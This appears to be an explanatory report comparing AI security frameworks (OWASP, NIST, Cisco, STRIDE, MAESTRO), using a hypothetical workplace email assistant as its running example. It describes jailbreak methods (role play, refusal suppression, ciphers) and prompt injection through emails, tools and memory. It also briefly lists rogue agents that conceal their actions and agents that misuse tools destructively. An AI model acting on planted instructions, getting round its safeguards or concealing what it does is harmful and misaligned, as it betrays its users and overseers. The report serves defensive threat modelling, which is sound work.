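The ninth entry refers to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages. RAG systems usually find relevant documents by looking for passages whose embeddings are close to the question's.

### What changed in 2026

Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. According to Invicti, this is the move on which practitioners' votes and the incident records OWASP weighed alongside them match most clearly. Jeremy London of Keeper Security gives the likely reason in an article by the security company ReversingLabs. Most early applications were chat interfaces or took a single step with a tool, but by 2026 the typical application was an agent that had memory and file access and could carry out long tasks.

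Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, tells ReversingLabs that he doubts the new rank. He argues that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency leaves a company less secure. But OWASP objects only to agency beyond what the job requires, so a system built to repair code can keep its access to the code. Letting the workplace assistant delete documents would not improve security.

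Unbounded Consumption climbed furthest, from tenth to sixth. Invicti reports that OWASP's entry now centres on cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can spend almost nothing to trigger very expensive computation. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent may call several tools and retry each call that fails. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security says in the ReversingLabs article that one request can become dozens or hundreds of operations.

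A limit on the number of requests gives little protection, because a single email that sends the workplace assistant into a loop counts as only one request. According to Citadelo, OWASP now recommends token budgets and, much like ATLAS, caps on spending and loops. These limits also help when an agent gets stuck without being attacked.

OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure because the system prompt is only part of the context hidden from the user. The rest includes tool descriptions, retrieved internal policies, and other developer instructions. An attacker who obtains this material can write a more targeted injection or learn which tools are worth misusing. Invicti says OWASP grades the severity from informational to critical, depending on what the exposure makes possible.

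OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover everything in the context. Like MITRE, OWASP tells developers to keep secrets out of the context, and according to SC Media they should also never rely on the context alone to enforce a rule. Suppose the workplace assistant's system prompt forbids sending contracts outside the company. An attacker who reads the rule learns what to get around, and the prompt can't guarantee that the model will follow it. The company needs the mail server to block such messages.

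Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened it. The category is easy to confuse with Excessive Agency. A program that runs a database query exactly as the model wrote it is an example of improper output handling. If its database account can delete every record, that is excessive agency. The 2026 entry adds two ways output can do harm: a coding assistant's answer may contain control characters that a terminal executes instead of displaying, and a chat window may automatically load an image from an address in the answer, the leak ATLAS calls LLM Response Rendering.

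In the ReversingLabs article, Advait Patel, creator of the OWASP tool DockSec, calls output handling's fall "a relative move on a crowded list". He thinks the risks above it became more urgent, while output handling became no safer. If he is right, a company that fixed its output handling last year because it ranked fifth has no reason to give it less attention now.

### The ten risks for agents

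By 2025 one entry on excessive agency no longer seemed enough to OWASP. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say the project wanted to cover the security of agents in more depth. More than 100 people contributed to the list, and its review board included members from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The identifiers begin with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative.

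The last column lists the incidents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues name in their launch post. Several definitions follow a summary by the login company Auth0.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, for example with a hidden prompt. | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively. | Amazon Q |
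| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope. | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent connects to while running, such as an MCP server. | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes and runs a command that gives an attacker control of the server. | AutoGPT |
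| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants bad data in the agent's memory, and the agent acts on it later. | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or intercepts messages between agents. | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and grows as it goes. | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. | None |
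| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose, acts on its own account or conceals what it is doing. | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that these are not theoretical risks, but they name no incident in the post for four of the ten. They also list the GitHub exploit under supply chain vulnerabilities. Agent Goal Hijack looks like a better fit, because the exploit is apparently the incident that Shen and colleagues describe, in which nobody had tampered with either tool.

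The list also follows a principle that the security company Aikido reports as "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This extends the older rule of least privilege, which limits what a program may access, to how much it may do without asking.

### When a component becomes an actor

OWASP assigns risks to its lists according to the model's role. The list for language-model applications treats the model as a component inside an application. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads say a risk belongs on the agentic list once the model becomes an actor, with tools it can call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences.

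*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from Mend.io, another security vendor, turns this into three questions about any AI system. Can it call tools? Does it keep anything between sessions? What can it write to, and what depends on that? The answers for the workplace assistant would change as the company extended it.

Suppose the first version only answers questions about company policy. Ordinary software fetches the documents, and the model keeps no data from one conversation to the next. Because the model is only one component, the list for language-model applications is enough. The developer would check whether the index keeps personnel files separate from travel rules, and whether the chat window loads images from unknown addresses.

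In the next version the assistant saves notes about each employee, so Memory and Context Poisoning now applies. Because of the mail tool, the developer must also consider Tool Misuse and, under Identity and Privilege Abuse, whose account the assistant sends from. If the company later lets the assistant place orders through a supplier's agent, a forged message could trigger an order (ASI07), and a misread quantity could pass from the order to the invoice and the payment (ASI08).

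None of these additions removes the earlier risks. The finished assistant still searches an index and displays its answers in a chat window, so the company still needs the first list. Invicti reports that OWASP considers the two lists complementary and says neither is complete alone. Treating them as complementary is more sensible than saying that risk moves from one list to the other, but it gives a company with an agent 20 entries to read.

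The boundary between the component and agentic lists is also imprecise. Excessive Agency is third on the list for components, although a model with no tools can hardly have excessive agency. OWASP may have kept it there because developers often add a tool or two without thinking of their product as an agent, and they might never open a list for agents. Invicti notes that the entry now refers readers to the agentic list.

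### The price of a short list

New attacks keep appearing, but OWASP's list stays at ten entries, so each entry has to cover more. In 2026, OWASP added sabotaged fine-tuning to Data and Model Poisoning. The most crowded entry, Unbounded Consumption, covers service crashes, enormous bills and model theft, which harm a company in different ways and may come from different attackers.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* attributes all three attacks to the same kind of vulnerability, an application that lets people use the model without limit. This is a good reason to group them in a list meant to guide repairs, since one set of limits works against all three. The limits work least well against theft, because a patient attacker can copy a model slowly through many accounts, each of which stays within its quota. The model's developer could set the limits, consider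 the entry dealt with and still have the model stolen.

Critics also object that the list mixes causes with consequences. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design flaw, and disclosure of sensitive information is a result. A single theft can involve all three, so it is unclear what ranking one above another means. The agentic list has the same problem. Straiker, a company that tests agents, describes a chain in which a hijacked goal (ASI01) leads to tool misuse (ASI02) and then to cascading failures (ASI08), which people miss because they trust the agent too much (ASI09).

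OWASP partly answers this in the 2026 guide by arranging the ten risks as a target with three rings. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes them:

- The outer ring holds the entry points: Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning.
- The middle ring holds the amplifiers, which carry an attack further: Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling.
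- The centre holds the impacts: Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation.

The rings show how the risks connect, but some risks fit in more than one. OWASP says a model's false statement can trigger a tool call, so misinformation can be the first step in a chain of events as well as the last.

The rings also suggest a different order of work from the ranking. Help Net Security quotes the project leads' main advice, which is to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. That system is mostly the middle ring, whose four risks rank third, eighth, ninth and tenth. A developer who fixes only the top five risks will therefore address just one of them.

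People do tend to stop partway down a ranked list, or at least to treat it as if it were divided into groups. In *The Top-Ten Effect*, Isaac and Schindler (2014) ran six studies on how consumers read ranked lists, such as those of business schools. Participants mentally divided the lists into groups and exaggerated the difference between neighbouring items on either side of a boundary. Security teams may read more carefully than consumers, but a manager who asks for "the top five" creates the same kind of boundary. Improper Output Handling fell out of the top five between 2025 and 2026, even though its scope grew.

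OWASP could reply that its order is a starting point for an average application, and that each company should adjust it, which is quick with only ten entries. The developer of the workplace assistant can remove the entries that don't apply and move up those that are easy to fix. For instance, the image leak is ranked tenth, but the developer can close it by turning off automatic image loading in the chat window.

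## Taxonomies ordered by what the attacker wants

Some researchers prefer to classify attacks by criteria that change slowly, such as what the attacker wants and what access the attack requires, because a company that sorts its incidents by OWASP's list for language-model applications or MITRE's ATLAS has to keep revising its records. Number six on OWASP's list was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is now Unbounded Consumption, and MITRE added 66 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS in ten months. Attackers will keep finding new ways to word a prompt or disguise a file, but most still want to stop a system working, make it do the wrong thing or get information out of it, so a new method should fit an existing category.

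Shen and colleagues complain that ATT&CK has no proper place for tool description poisoning, but NIST's taxonomy can classify it without a new category. An analyst would ask what the attacker controls (text that the model reads while it runs) and what the attacker wants (private files, for example). The answers put the attack in the same class as a planted email used to steal files.

The drawback is that defenders learn less from a class that covers both attacks, because the two need different fixes. The company can vet the servers its assistant connects to, but it can't vet everyone who sends it email.

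### NIST's criteria

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy, which classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. This March 2025 edition is still the latest that NIST lists. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the first page of the index of attacks and left the correction for a future revision.

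Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so it excludes intrusions using a stolen password, which ATLAS covers. It also excludes failures without an adversary, such as simple inaccuracy.

They have separate taxonomies for predictive and generative AI. Against a predictive model, the typical attack during use is evasion, in which someone alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, as when a few changes to a stop sign make a car's software identify it as a speed limit sign. The boundary between predictive and generative AI depends partly on use, because developers also use generative models for prediction, as in the recruiter's CV-scoring system that David C describes. The hidden line in the CV changes a score, like evasion,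 but it works by giving instructions to a language model. An analyst would do better to use the generative taxonomy, since its remedies address instructions.

The stage is either training or deployment. With generative AI, one organisation often trains the model and another builds the application, so the workplace assistant could contain a flaw that an attacker planted at the company that trained its model.

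Attacks range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker can do little more than use it. Keeping a model's details secret does not fully protect it. Researchers have used openly available models to compute strings of text that defeat refusals, and some of those strings also worked on closed models.

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues name four capabilities. The last column below applies them to the workplace assistant.

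| Capability | What the attacker can do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change some of the training examples | A customer whose support tickets the company uses for training |
| Query access | Send prompts and read the answers | Any employee |
| Resource control | Change documents, web pages or other material that the model reads while running | Anyone who can send the company an email |
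| Model control | Change the model's parameters | The model's supplier, or someone with access to its fine-tuning service |

A company could usefully fill in that column for its own system before reading about any attack. Resource control usually has the longest list of names, and it is the list the company can do least to shorten.

### Four objectives for generative AI

In this taxonomy, an attacker's objective is the system property they want to violate, not their motive for violating it. A thief who sells contract files and a rival who reads them have the same objective, even though only the thief wants money.

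| Objective | What the attacker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | To disrupt other people's access to the system | Text on a web page tells the model to complete a long, repetitive task before it answers. |
| Integrity violation | To make the system misperform and produce output that suits the attacker | A planted document makes a chatbot summarise a source wrongly or hide it. |
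| Privacy compromise | To obtain restricted information from the system | A malicious email makes an assistant forward other emails to the attacker. |
| Misuse enablement | To get around the owner's restrictions on how people use the system | A user jailbreaks a model to obtain an answer it would normally refuse. |

As is customary in research on attacks against machine learning, Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for what most security specialists would call "confidentiality". Their privacy category therefore includes theft of a model's weights, which is not a privacy violation in the ordinary sense.

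Misuse enablement exists only in the generative taxonomy, because a model that labels photographs can't write malware for its user. Attacks in the other three categories usually harm the system's owner or its users. In misuse enablement, a user who jailbreaks a model gets the service they wanted, and the harm may fall on someone who has never used it.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't list the kinds of misuse. Developers forbid different things, but the methods for getting around the restrictions are often the same whether the attacker wants instructions for a weapon or a fraudulent letter. The attack categories therefore don't have to change when a developer rewrites its content policy.

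### Supply chains, prompts and agents

NIST's index lists supply-chain attacks as a fifth heading alongside the four attacker objectives. This breaks the taxonomy's rule of grouping attacks by objective, because a supply chain is a route into the system. Someone who offers developers a poisoned model might have any of the four objectives.

Some publishers distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the domains and replace their content. In other cases, the attacker publishes a complete model with a backdoor in it. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive when the next developer fine-tunes the model or gives it more safety training.

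A direct prompting attack comes from the system's main user. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "direct prompt injection" for cases in which the user's instructions compete with more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. They divide the manual methods of jailbreaking by why they work:

- Competing objectives: the attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. Role play belongs here, and so does the refusal suppression that Schulhoff and colleagues saw in their competition.
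- Mismatched generalization: the attacker writes in a form that the model understands but that its safety training didn't cover, such as Morse code, Pig Latin or a less common language.

The case for stable criteria is strongest here. If someone discovers next month that a model will answer forbidden questions in an invented cipher, the attack falls under mismatched generalization. The developer also learns from this classification that blocking that one cipher would leave all the others available.

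In an indirect prompt injection, the main user is often the victim. The attack can serve at least three of the objectives. An attacker can damage availability by telling a chatbot that it may not use its search tool, or by having it swap letters for lookalikes so that the next program can't read its output. Researchers compromised privacy by planting instructions that made a model coax the user into revealing his name and then pass it on. An injected email could even spread by itself if it contained instructions for each assistant that read it to send copies to everyone in the address book.

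Vassilev and colleagues give agents only two paragraphs. They treat an agent as software that calls a model repeatedly, so it is vulnerable to the attacks on generative models, and its tools make those attacks more harmful. They say research on agent security is in its early stages. That was reasonable in March 2025, but the section is thin today.

A longer section would probably not need a new objective, but the criteria include no way to record how long an attack lasts or how far it spreads. A planted instruction that affects one answer can have the same stage, objective and capability as one that stays in the assistant's memory for a year. ATLAS separates them with its Persistence column.

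### The limits of known defences

Vassilev and colleagues list defences for each class of attack but acknowledge that these guarantee little. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the machine learning in common use, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

Vassilev and colleagues also cite theoretical limits on what defences could achieve. One result shows that no model can serve as a filter that catches every forbidden output. Another shows that if training a model to behave well leaves any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. That matters less if the prompt is very hard to find, and they still recommend adversarial testing because it can make an attack require more resources than many attackers will commit.

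Defences also have practical limits. A detector that looks for malicious prompts can itself be attacked, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Rewording a user's input before the model sees it can disrupt an attack but also make the answers worse. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have still extracted some of it. Publishers can issue a cryptographic fingerprint of each training data file, which lets developers check that the file hasn't changed since, but not that it was clean to begin with.

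New defences also tend to seem powerful at first and then fail quickly against attacks that their inventors hadn't foreseen. Vassilev and colleagues say researchers who propose a defence should try hard to break it themselves, but this is slow and difficult.

Vassilev and colleagues advise designing the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. David C and OWASP's project leads came to much the same conclusion. Vassilev and colleagues suggest, for example, using several models with different permissions. In the workplace assistant, a model with no tools could read the supplier's email and pass only the delivery date, in a fixed format, to a second model that controls the mail tool. An instruction hidden in the email would not reach that second model.

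Taxonomies ordered by what the attacker wants don't rank attacks by priority or set how much risk a company should accept, because both depend on the application. A developer with two weeks before launch still needs OWASP for that guidance.

### Cisco's framework, from objective to procedure

Cisco published a much larger taxonomy in December 2025. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. It doesn't count procedures, the level below sub-techniques, because there are too many and they change too fast. Separate lists cover 14 threats to MCP and 22 to the supply chain, each with references to the main taxonomy.

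Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* recommends each level to a different reader. Executives can work with objectives and security leaders with techniques, while engineers study sub-techniques and testers build procedures. A single branch shows how the levels fit together:

| Level | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | OB-003 Masquerading / Obfuscation / Impersonation | The attacker wants to pass as someone or something else. |
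| Technique | AITech-3.1, with the same name | The attacker assumes a false identity inside an AI system. |
| Sub-technique | AISubtech-3.1.2 Trusted Agent Spoofing | The attacker poses as a legitimate agent or MCP service, so that other agents trust what it sends. |
| Procedure | No entry | The attacker registers a malicious tool under the name of the real database tool and gives it a higher priority. |

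When an agent calls the database tool by name, it reaches the attacker's copy, and the attacker can read or change the query. With the detail at the lower levels, a tester can try the attack using a harmless duplicate, and a developer can stop agents from choosing a tool by name alone.

The top of the branch is weaker. Chang and colleagues define an objective as the attacker's ultimate goal, but impersonating a database tool is usually a means to something else, which in their example is getting the data. Jailbreak is the name of both an objective and its only technique, and the objectives called Supply Chain Compromise and Multi-Modal / Cross-Modal Risks describe a route and a type of input. Several of Cisco's top-level headings therefore don't name a goal, compared with one of NIST's.

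The labels aren't stable yet either. AITech-1.3 is Multi-Agent Prompt Injection in the body of the report but Goal Manipulation in the appendix, and OB-005 changes from System Manipulation to Persistence. A company that tagged an incident "OB-005" would need to say which label it meant, and avoiding that problem was much of the reason for choosing a taxonomy over a matrix.

### Security and safety in one taxonomy

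Cisco's taxonomy differs most from NIST's in how it treats harmful content. Chang and colleagues define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, availability attacks and loss of integrity. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, in line with human values. The taxonomy covers both, which Cisco calls "inseparable".

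The argument is that attackers ignore the division between security and content problems. One prompt injection might both get past a content filter and extract confidential training data. A jailbreak defeats a control, which is a security matter, but its result may be hate speech or working malware. If the security team handles only the injection and the content team only the output, each may fix only half the problem.

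The combination is useful to testers. Chang and colleagues recommend checking whether different jailbreak methods can force a model to produce each type of harmful content. The framework's five jailbreak sub-techniques and 25 content categories give 125 pairs to test, and a method that fails on a model when the subject is malware may work when the subject is financial fraud. A tester who had only NIST's category of misuse enablement would have to write the list of subjects herself. According to Cisco, the AI agent standard AIUC-1 will link the risks in Cisco's framework to the standard's own requirements and controls.

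Attacks that cross a boundary are a reason to connect two lists, but they don't show that the lists should be merged. All 25 content categories are sub-techniques of a single technique, Harmful Content, and make up more than a fifth of Cisco's 112 sub-techniques. A sub-technique is supposed to be a particular way of carrying out an attack, but a model can produce profanity (AISubtech-15.1.11) without an attacker. Chang and colleagues themselves say that harmful output need not result from an attack.

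Suppose the workplace assistant tells an employee the wrong date for the March delivery. If the model made the date up, the developer should improve the retrieval or show the employee the source. If a supplier's email contained hidden text that changed the date, the company has to deal with an attacker. Both events fit the sub-technique Hallucinations / Misinformation, so a manager who counts the incidents under that label can't tell whether attacks are increasing. Cisco also lists a leak of confidential information among safety failures, though most companies would call it a security breach.

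Chang and colleagues first describe the taxonomy as two components, one for technical threats and one for harmful content. This arrangement is better than the one in their report's appendix. A company that kept the components separate could record an incident's cause from one list and its result from the other, and leave the cause blank when there was no attack. It could still test all 125 combinations.

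### Cisco's criticisms of other frameworks

Chang and colleagues argue that a new taxonomy was needed because each existing one covers only part of the subject. They find gaps in ATLAS on content safety, multimodal attacks (those that use images, sound or other inputs besides text) and agent orchestration (how agents work together and use tools). Their comparison table marks ATLAS "No" on all three. The ATLAS data for July 2026 only partly supports this.

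The criticism is strongest on content safety. None of ATLAS's 16 tactics concerns harmful output, and MITRE defines Impact as an attempt to manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy the victim's AI systems and data. ATLAS lists jailbreaks, but under Privilege Escalation, which concerns the permissions an attacker gains, not the model's output.

The "No" for multimodal attacks is too harsh. Much of early ATLAS dealt with image classifiers, and its entry on disguised prompts includes instructions hidden in an image's pixels. MITRE also lists sensors among the possible targets of Initial Access. Cisco does go further in places. For example, its technique Fusion Payload Split appears to cover an instruction that the attacker splits between, say, a picture and a caption so that neither part looks suspicious alone.

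Cisco's rating of MITRE on agents and tools was already wrong when Cisco published it, because MITRE had added techniques for agents that October and November. MITRE has since applied its Agentic AI label even to general techniques, such as acquiring public datasets and models. A narrower and fairer criticism would be that the agent techniques from those two months mostly deal with one agent and its tools, whereas Cisco has entries for a rogue agent that joins a group and for attacks on the protocols that connect agents and tools.

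Chang and colleagues also object that ATLAS prescribes no controls, but they concede their own first release doesn't fully match objectives to controls. Their "No" for OWASP's coverage of multimodal attacks is out of date, since the 2026 list covers instructions injected through images, audio and video.

Cisco has a commercial reason to find gaps. It sells a security product called AI Defense and has built the framework into it, though it describes the framework as vendor-agnostic. The online version, Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, appears under the AI Defense name. Cisco chose the seven rows of the comparison table and gave itself "Yes" in every one. It rated NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, "Partial" on AI security, even though two of the taxonomy's six authors work for Cisco.

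### Several objectives, or an unknown one

Attacks that serve more than one objective are hard to classify in both taxonomies. NIST defines an integrity violation as making a system misperform in the attacker's favour, which fits almost every successful prompt injection. An assistant that forwards contract files to a stranger, for example, has both misperformed and leaked information. Vassilev and colleagues accept such overlaps and list an attack under every objective it applies to. Prompt injection appears under all four objectives with the same identifier, so an analyst can record the method and the objective separately.

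Chang and colleagues assign each technique to one objective, while acknowledging that many techniques serve several. This makes the techniques easy to count but hard to find. They place Detection Evasion under Supply Chain Compromise, where a team worried about evasion would be unlikely to look, although they say it helps with nearly every other objective. The false database tool, by contrast, could fit several techniques. Judging by their names, Namespace Collision, Dependency Name Squatting and Tool Shadowing would describe it about as well as Trusted Agent Spoofing does, and each is under a different objective. Two companies could therefore classify the same attack differently, and their reports would appear to describe different attacks.

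An analyst may also not know the attacker's objective. NIST reduces this difficulty by asking which property the attacker violated, since a company can often see that files were taken without knowing why. The difficulty remains when an attack is unfinished. Vassilev and colleagues class model extraction as a privacy compromise but say it is often a step towards another attack, so a burst of odd queries might come from a competitor copying the model or from someone preparing to hijack it. A poisoned model is even harder to classify because it behaves normally until it encounters a trigger phrase. The company can immediately record that someone had control of the model during training, but it may have to leave the objective blank until somebody finds the phrase.

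## Design-based threat modelling: starting from one's own system

The workplace assistant's mail tool can send to any address. No matrix, Top 10 list or taxonomy contains that fact, because it may not be true of other assistants. Supporters of design-based threat modelling therefore argue that a company should begin with its own system. Microsoft's advice is to "Start with assets, not attacks". It counts the safety of users who may act on a system's output as an asset, along with databases and passwords.

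Two companies could run the same model in the same software, but give one assistant the ability to send email by itself and let the other only draft it. The ATLAS entry on exfiltration through tools is the same for both, but only the first company can lose its contract files by email without an employee pressing "send". An attack's severity also depends on the design. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to real systems, gives an attack that wastes a model's tokens a higher severity score in one worked scenario than in its general list, because the attacker in that scenario needs no special privileges.

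Analysts usually start with a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists its four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. For the workplace assistant, the employee and the supplier are external entities. The model, the software that assembles its prompt and the mail tool are processes. The mailbox, the document index and the saved notes are data stores, and the arrows between these elements are data flows. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parties or components that the company trusts to different degrees. The supplier's email crosses one of these boundaries on its way into the mailbox.

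### STRIDE's six categories

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride* by the security company Bishop Fox. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a newer method, pairs each threat with the security property it violates. The last column of the table below applies the threats to the assistant.

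| Threat | Property violated | Workplace assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider writes under the supplier's name, and the assistant answers him as the supplier. |
| Tampering | Integrity | A planted email leads the assistant to save a false note about what an employee wants. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The assistant sends an order from an employee's account, and nobody can show whether she asked for it. |
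| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The document index returns personnel files to someone who asked about travel rules. |
| Denial of service | Availability | One email sends the assistant into a loop of tool calls that uses up the month's budget. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A supplier without an account gets the assistant to search the mailbox with an employee's permissions. |

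An analyst can go through the six STRIDE categories for every element of the diagram or for every interaction between two elements. STRIDE links kinds of element to kinds of threat, which shortens the work. For a data store, for instance, the analyst checks for information disclosure. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends reserving at least two hours for the meeting and expecting to spend the first hour agreeing on how the system works.

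Everything around the model is ordinary software, and STRIDE works well on it. STRIDE can also identify problems that the AI lists omit. For example, none of the ten risks on OWASP's list for language-model applications covers the disputed order in the repudiation row, but a company whose assistant buys things will eventually need to settle such a dispute.

The method works less well when applied to the model itself. Bishop Fox points out that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, and that one process may treat it as a trusted insider while another should treat it as a possibly hostile outsider. Suppose a real supplier sends an email containing hidden instructions for the assistant. The sender is genuine and nobody has altered the message on the way, so there is no spoofing or tampering, and the email enters the mailbox as the company intended. The model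 then reads it and follows the supplier's instructions. On the diagram, the arrow from the model to the mail tool lies entirely inside the trust boundary, so an analyst who concentrates on boundary crossings will overlook the data flow that causes the damage.

The simplest fix is to draw another trust boundary around the model and treat all its output as untrusted once it has taken in outside text. Analysts may still disagree about whether to classify the attack as elevation of privilege, based on its result, or as tampering with the model's instructions. The choice matters a good deal if a team is counting weaknesses by category, but little if it is only looking for them.

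Huang (2025) argues more broadly in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that STRIDE lacks the scope to address threats such as data poisoning. This goes too far, since poisoning a support ticket in the training data is tampering. But an analyst who doesn't already know that attackers poison training data won't think of support tickets when she reads "tampering".

Several variants try to supply that knowledge. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) supplements Microsoft's existing practice with guidance on threats to machine learning. STRIDE-AI, by Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani, adds machine-learning assets from data collection to deployment and identifies how each can fail, according to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues. *LLM in the Middle* reinterprets STRIDE's six categories for language models and pairs them with OWASP's, while *ASTRIDE*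 (2025) adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents.

Adding assets to STRIDE seems better than adding a category such as "attacks on agents". Each existing category describes the failure of a security property, but "attacks on agents" doesn't, so a hijacked assistant that leaks files would belong both there and under information disclosure. A longer list of assets gives the analyst more places to look without changing the categories.

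### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang built MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) to fill the gaps he saw in STRIDE and similar methods. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, published it in February 2025. The analyst sorts the system's parts into seven layers and checks each layer against its own list of threats.

| Layer | Workplace assistant | Some of Huang's threats |
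|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The language model | Backdoors, model theft, inputs crafted to fool the model |
| 2. Data Operations | The document index and saved notes | Poisoned training data, compromised RAG pipelines, theft from data stores |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | The software that assembles prompts and runs tools | Malicious code in libraries, weak checks on input |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The cloud servers | Infected software images, stolen computing power |
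| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Tests, logs and dashboards | Falsified logs, leaks through dashboards |
| 6. Security and Compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | Attacks on AI agents used for security |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | Employees, outside services and other companies' agents | Tool misuse, goal manipulation, impersonation |

MAESTRO's lists contain 50 threats, 13 of them in the seventh layer, but their coverage is uneven. None of them names prompt injection, which appears only later, as the threat to conversational agents that accept a wide range of input. An analyst using the lists would have to recognise it from its effects, such as goal manipulation. Every threat in layer 6 concerns AI agents that do security work, so a company without such agents would find nothing relevant there. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to agents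 that use the web, counts stolen cookies and API keys as threats to that layer, a reading that is more useful for the workplace assistant.

Huang also asks analysts to look for attacks that cross layers. In his example, an attacker breaks into the container that runs an agent (layer 4), plants malicious data in its data store (layer 2) and so corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). He names five kinds of cross-layer threat:

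- supply chain attacks, such as a compromised library that affects the agents built with it
- lateral movement from one layer to another
- privilege escalation, where rights gained in one layer open up others
- data leakage through a different layer from the one that holds the data
- goal misalignment cascades, where one corrupted agent passes its distorted aims to others

The full method has six steps. The team divides the system into layers, lists the threats in each, looks for threats that span layers, rates likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and then implements them and keeps monitoring. The rating step ranks threats for the company's own system, which neither ATLAS nor OWASP can do.

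*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) applies MAESTRO to the design of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf and uses signed "mandates" as proof of what the user authorised. The paper identifies 48 threats and rates eight of them high in at least one of the five ways a company might deploy the protocol. No complete public deployment existed, so the researchers built a testbed and demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight high-rated threats.

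Aviv and colleagues' main finding is that the signature protects the transaction after signing, but not the catalogue data, tool results and messages that shaped the purchase beforehand. An attacker who manipulates those can get a valid signature on a purchase the user never wanted. An analyst could hardly get this finding from a general list, because it depends on what this protocol signs and when. MAESTRO only partly accounts for it, since they also divided a payment into five phases and worked out the five deployments themselves.

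MAESTRO's layers are about to change. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which opened for peer review on 22 June, has ten layers in three domains. In the underlying architecture, described in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution; and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. Infrastructure used to be layer 4, so a company that has filed its threats by layer number will have to refile them.

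A more basic problem is that many developers put agents into production without a threat model, as Leath and Huang (2026) observe in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. They call MAESTRO an excellent conceptual map and want to bring it into the automated pipeline that developers use to release software.

### Attack graphs

A list of threats for each layer doesn't show which of them an attacker could string together. An attack graph does. ATAG, which Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, designed for applications made of several agents, extends an older program for company networks called MulVAL. The graph has three kinds of node:

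- Facts describe the system, such as which agent reads mail from the internet, which model it runs on and which safeguards it lacks.
- Rules state what follows from a combination of facts.
- Goals are what the attacker has achieved once a rule applies. A goal can then serve as a condition for the next rule.

The edges run from conditions to the rule that needs them, and from the rule to its goal. All the conditions of a rule must hold. A small graph for the workplace assistant might look like this:

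| Rule | Conditions | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone can email the company; the assistant reads the mailbox; the model sometimes obeys planted text | 1. The attacker steers the assistant |
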